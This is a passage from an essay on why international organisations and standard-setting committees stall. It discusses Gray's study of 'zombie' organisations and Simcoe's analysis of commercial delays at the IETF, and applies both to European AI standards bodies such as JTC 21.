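Gray found two features associated with staying alive. One was autonomy in practice, as in Lall's study. The other was the attractiveness of the secretariat's host city, which Gray used as a stand-in for staff quality. Gray measured attractiveness by comparing the city with other secretariat cities in the region on hardship pay, the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working in difficult places. Organisations in cities with more hardship pay were more likely to be zombies and less likely to be alive.

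The secretariat of CARICOM, the Caribbean trade organisation, shows how this can happen. CARICOM's members put it in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, and Georgetown became dangerous. By 2012, consultants were reporting that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts and that young staff stayed only long enough to improve their CVs. In Gray's model, an organisation facing about CARICOM's level of hardship is roughly as likely to be alive as to be a zombie.

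The study's weaknesses affect its headline figures more than its general idea. Countries may trade less than predicted for reasons that no secretariat can change. Any regression also leaves some pairs of countries below its prediction, so the method will almost always find some zombies. Difficult cities are also usually in difficult regions, and a region's problems could harm both trade and recruitment. Gray controlled for members' wealth and armed conflicts and, in further checks, for differences between regions, but hardship pay remains an indirect measure of staff quality.

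*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. It covers every kind of intergovernmental organisation over two centuries, so this share isn't comparable with Gray's 10%. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray instead distinguishes four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The brief compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, which works better for AI bodies because they have no equivalent of trade figures to measure their output. The Global Partnership on AI would count as changed after its merger with the OECD's work, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council as declining or dead.

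Gray's results support investing in good staff who are willing to stay, which is consistent with how turnover weakened the Global Partnership. The results have little bearing on the competition among German cities for the new AI institute, since none of those cities has Georgetown's problems. AI institutes instead have to compete for staff with the companies they test. The economic organisations in Gray's sample lasted 19 years on average, so most AI bodies have barely had time to become zombies.

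### When internet standards became valuable

Neither Lall nor Gray explains why a healthy body with capable people might still be late. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data over the internet. The manuscript and the abstract of the version published in the *American Economic Review* (Simcoe, 2012) both link the slowdown in standard setting between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would benefit.

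The IETF began as a small group of mostly academic and government researchers. People from private companies made up roughly half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which requires well over half of active participants, but not all, to agree. The chair judges when a group has reached it.

Simcoe first uses a model to explain why commercial interests might slow this down. Every participant prefers its own design, since the losers may have to rebuild products or pay for a licence. Some waiting is worthwhile because the designs improve. But a company that is about to lose has a reason to keep arguing in the hope of winning later. The others can offer concessions to win its agreement, such as a technical compromise or a cheap licence. If these concessions require giving up a lot, the committee keeps arguing past the point at which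 a decision would have been better for the group as a whole.

To test this, Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts from 1993 to 2003 and measured how many of the email domains on each group's mailing list were commercial. Simcoe called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might be slow simply because their technology is complicated, so Simcoe needed a comparison. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process but don't tell companies what to do. There is less reason to fight over them. The main calculation has this form:

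*T* = α*S* + β*C* + τ(*S* × *C*) + other factors

Here *T* is the number of days from first to last draft, *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for another document, and *C* is the commercial share in percentage points. The coefficient β measures delays that affect both kinds of document in commercial groups, and τ measures the additional delay for standards. Simcoe estimated τ at 7.8 days, with a standard error of 1.9.

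The commercial share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies an extra 30 × 7.8 = 234 days, or nearly eight months. That is a substantial part of the 774 days that proposed standards took on average. Simcoe's other estimates range from 5.4 to 12.3 days per point, which would mean a delay of about five to 12 months. The delay was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were inventing new products, and much smaller for basic routing.

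The extra delay for standards was also about five months longer when a draft had an academic or non-profit author. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer in a deal because they don't have patents to trade or interests in several committees. They may also be defending a better design, and Simcoe didn't measure whether the extra time benefited users.

The study is most relevant to the mandate. If commercial stakes slow a committee down, legal force may too, which could help explain JTC 21's delays. Simcoe didn't study deadlines, so the study doesn't show that one would have helped.

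European AI standards differ from internet standards in ways that could make agreement either easier or harder. Two companies can usually comply with the same AI standard using different products, so fewer companies may lose outright than when a committee picks one data format. But while IETF engineers can connect two machines and see whether they exchange data, no comparable test can settle how much bias in hiring software is acceptable, so experts can keep disagreeing even if nobody has a commercial interest in the answer. AI products also change during the committee's discussions, which makes an eight-month delay matter more.

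The IETF has a partial remedy that JTC 21 could use more. When an idea is too new or controversial for a standard, a working group can publish it as an experimental document so that engineers can try it. The IETF did this with a proposal for managing internet congestion, and engineers later resubmitted the ideas as a standard. A provisional European test for bias would give companies no presumption of conformity, but they could find out which parts work before arguing over a binding version.
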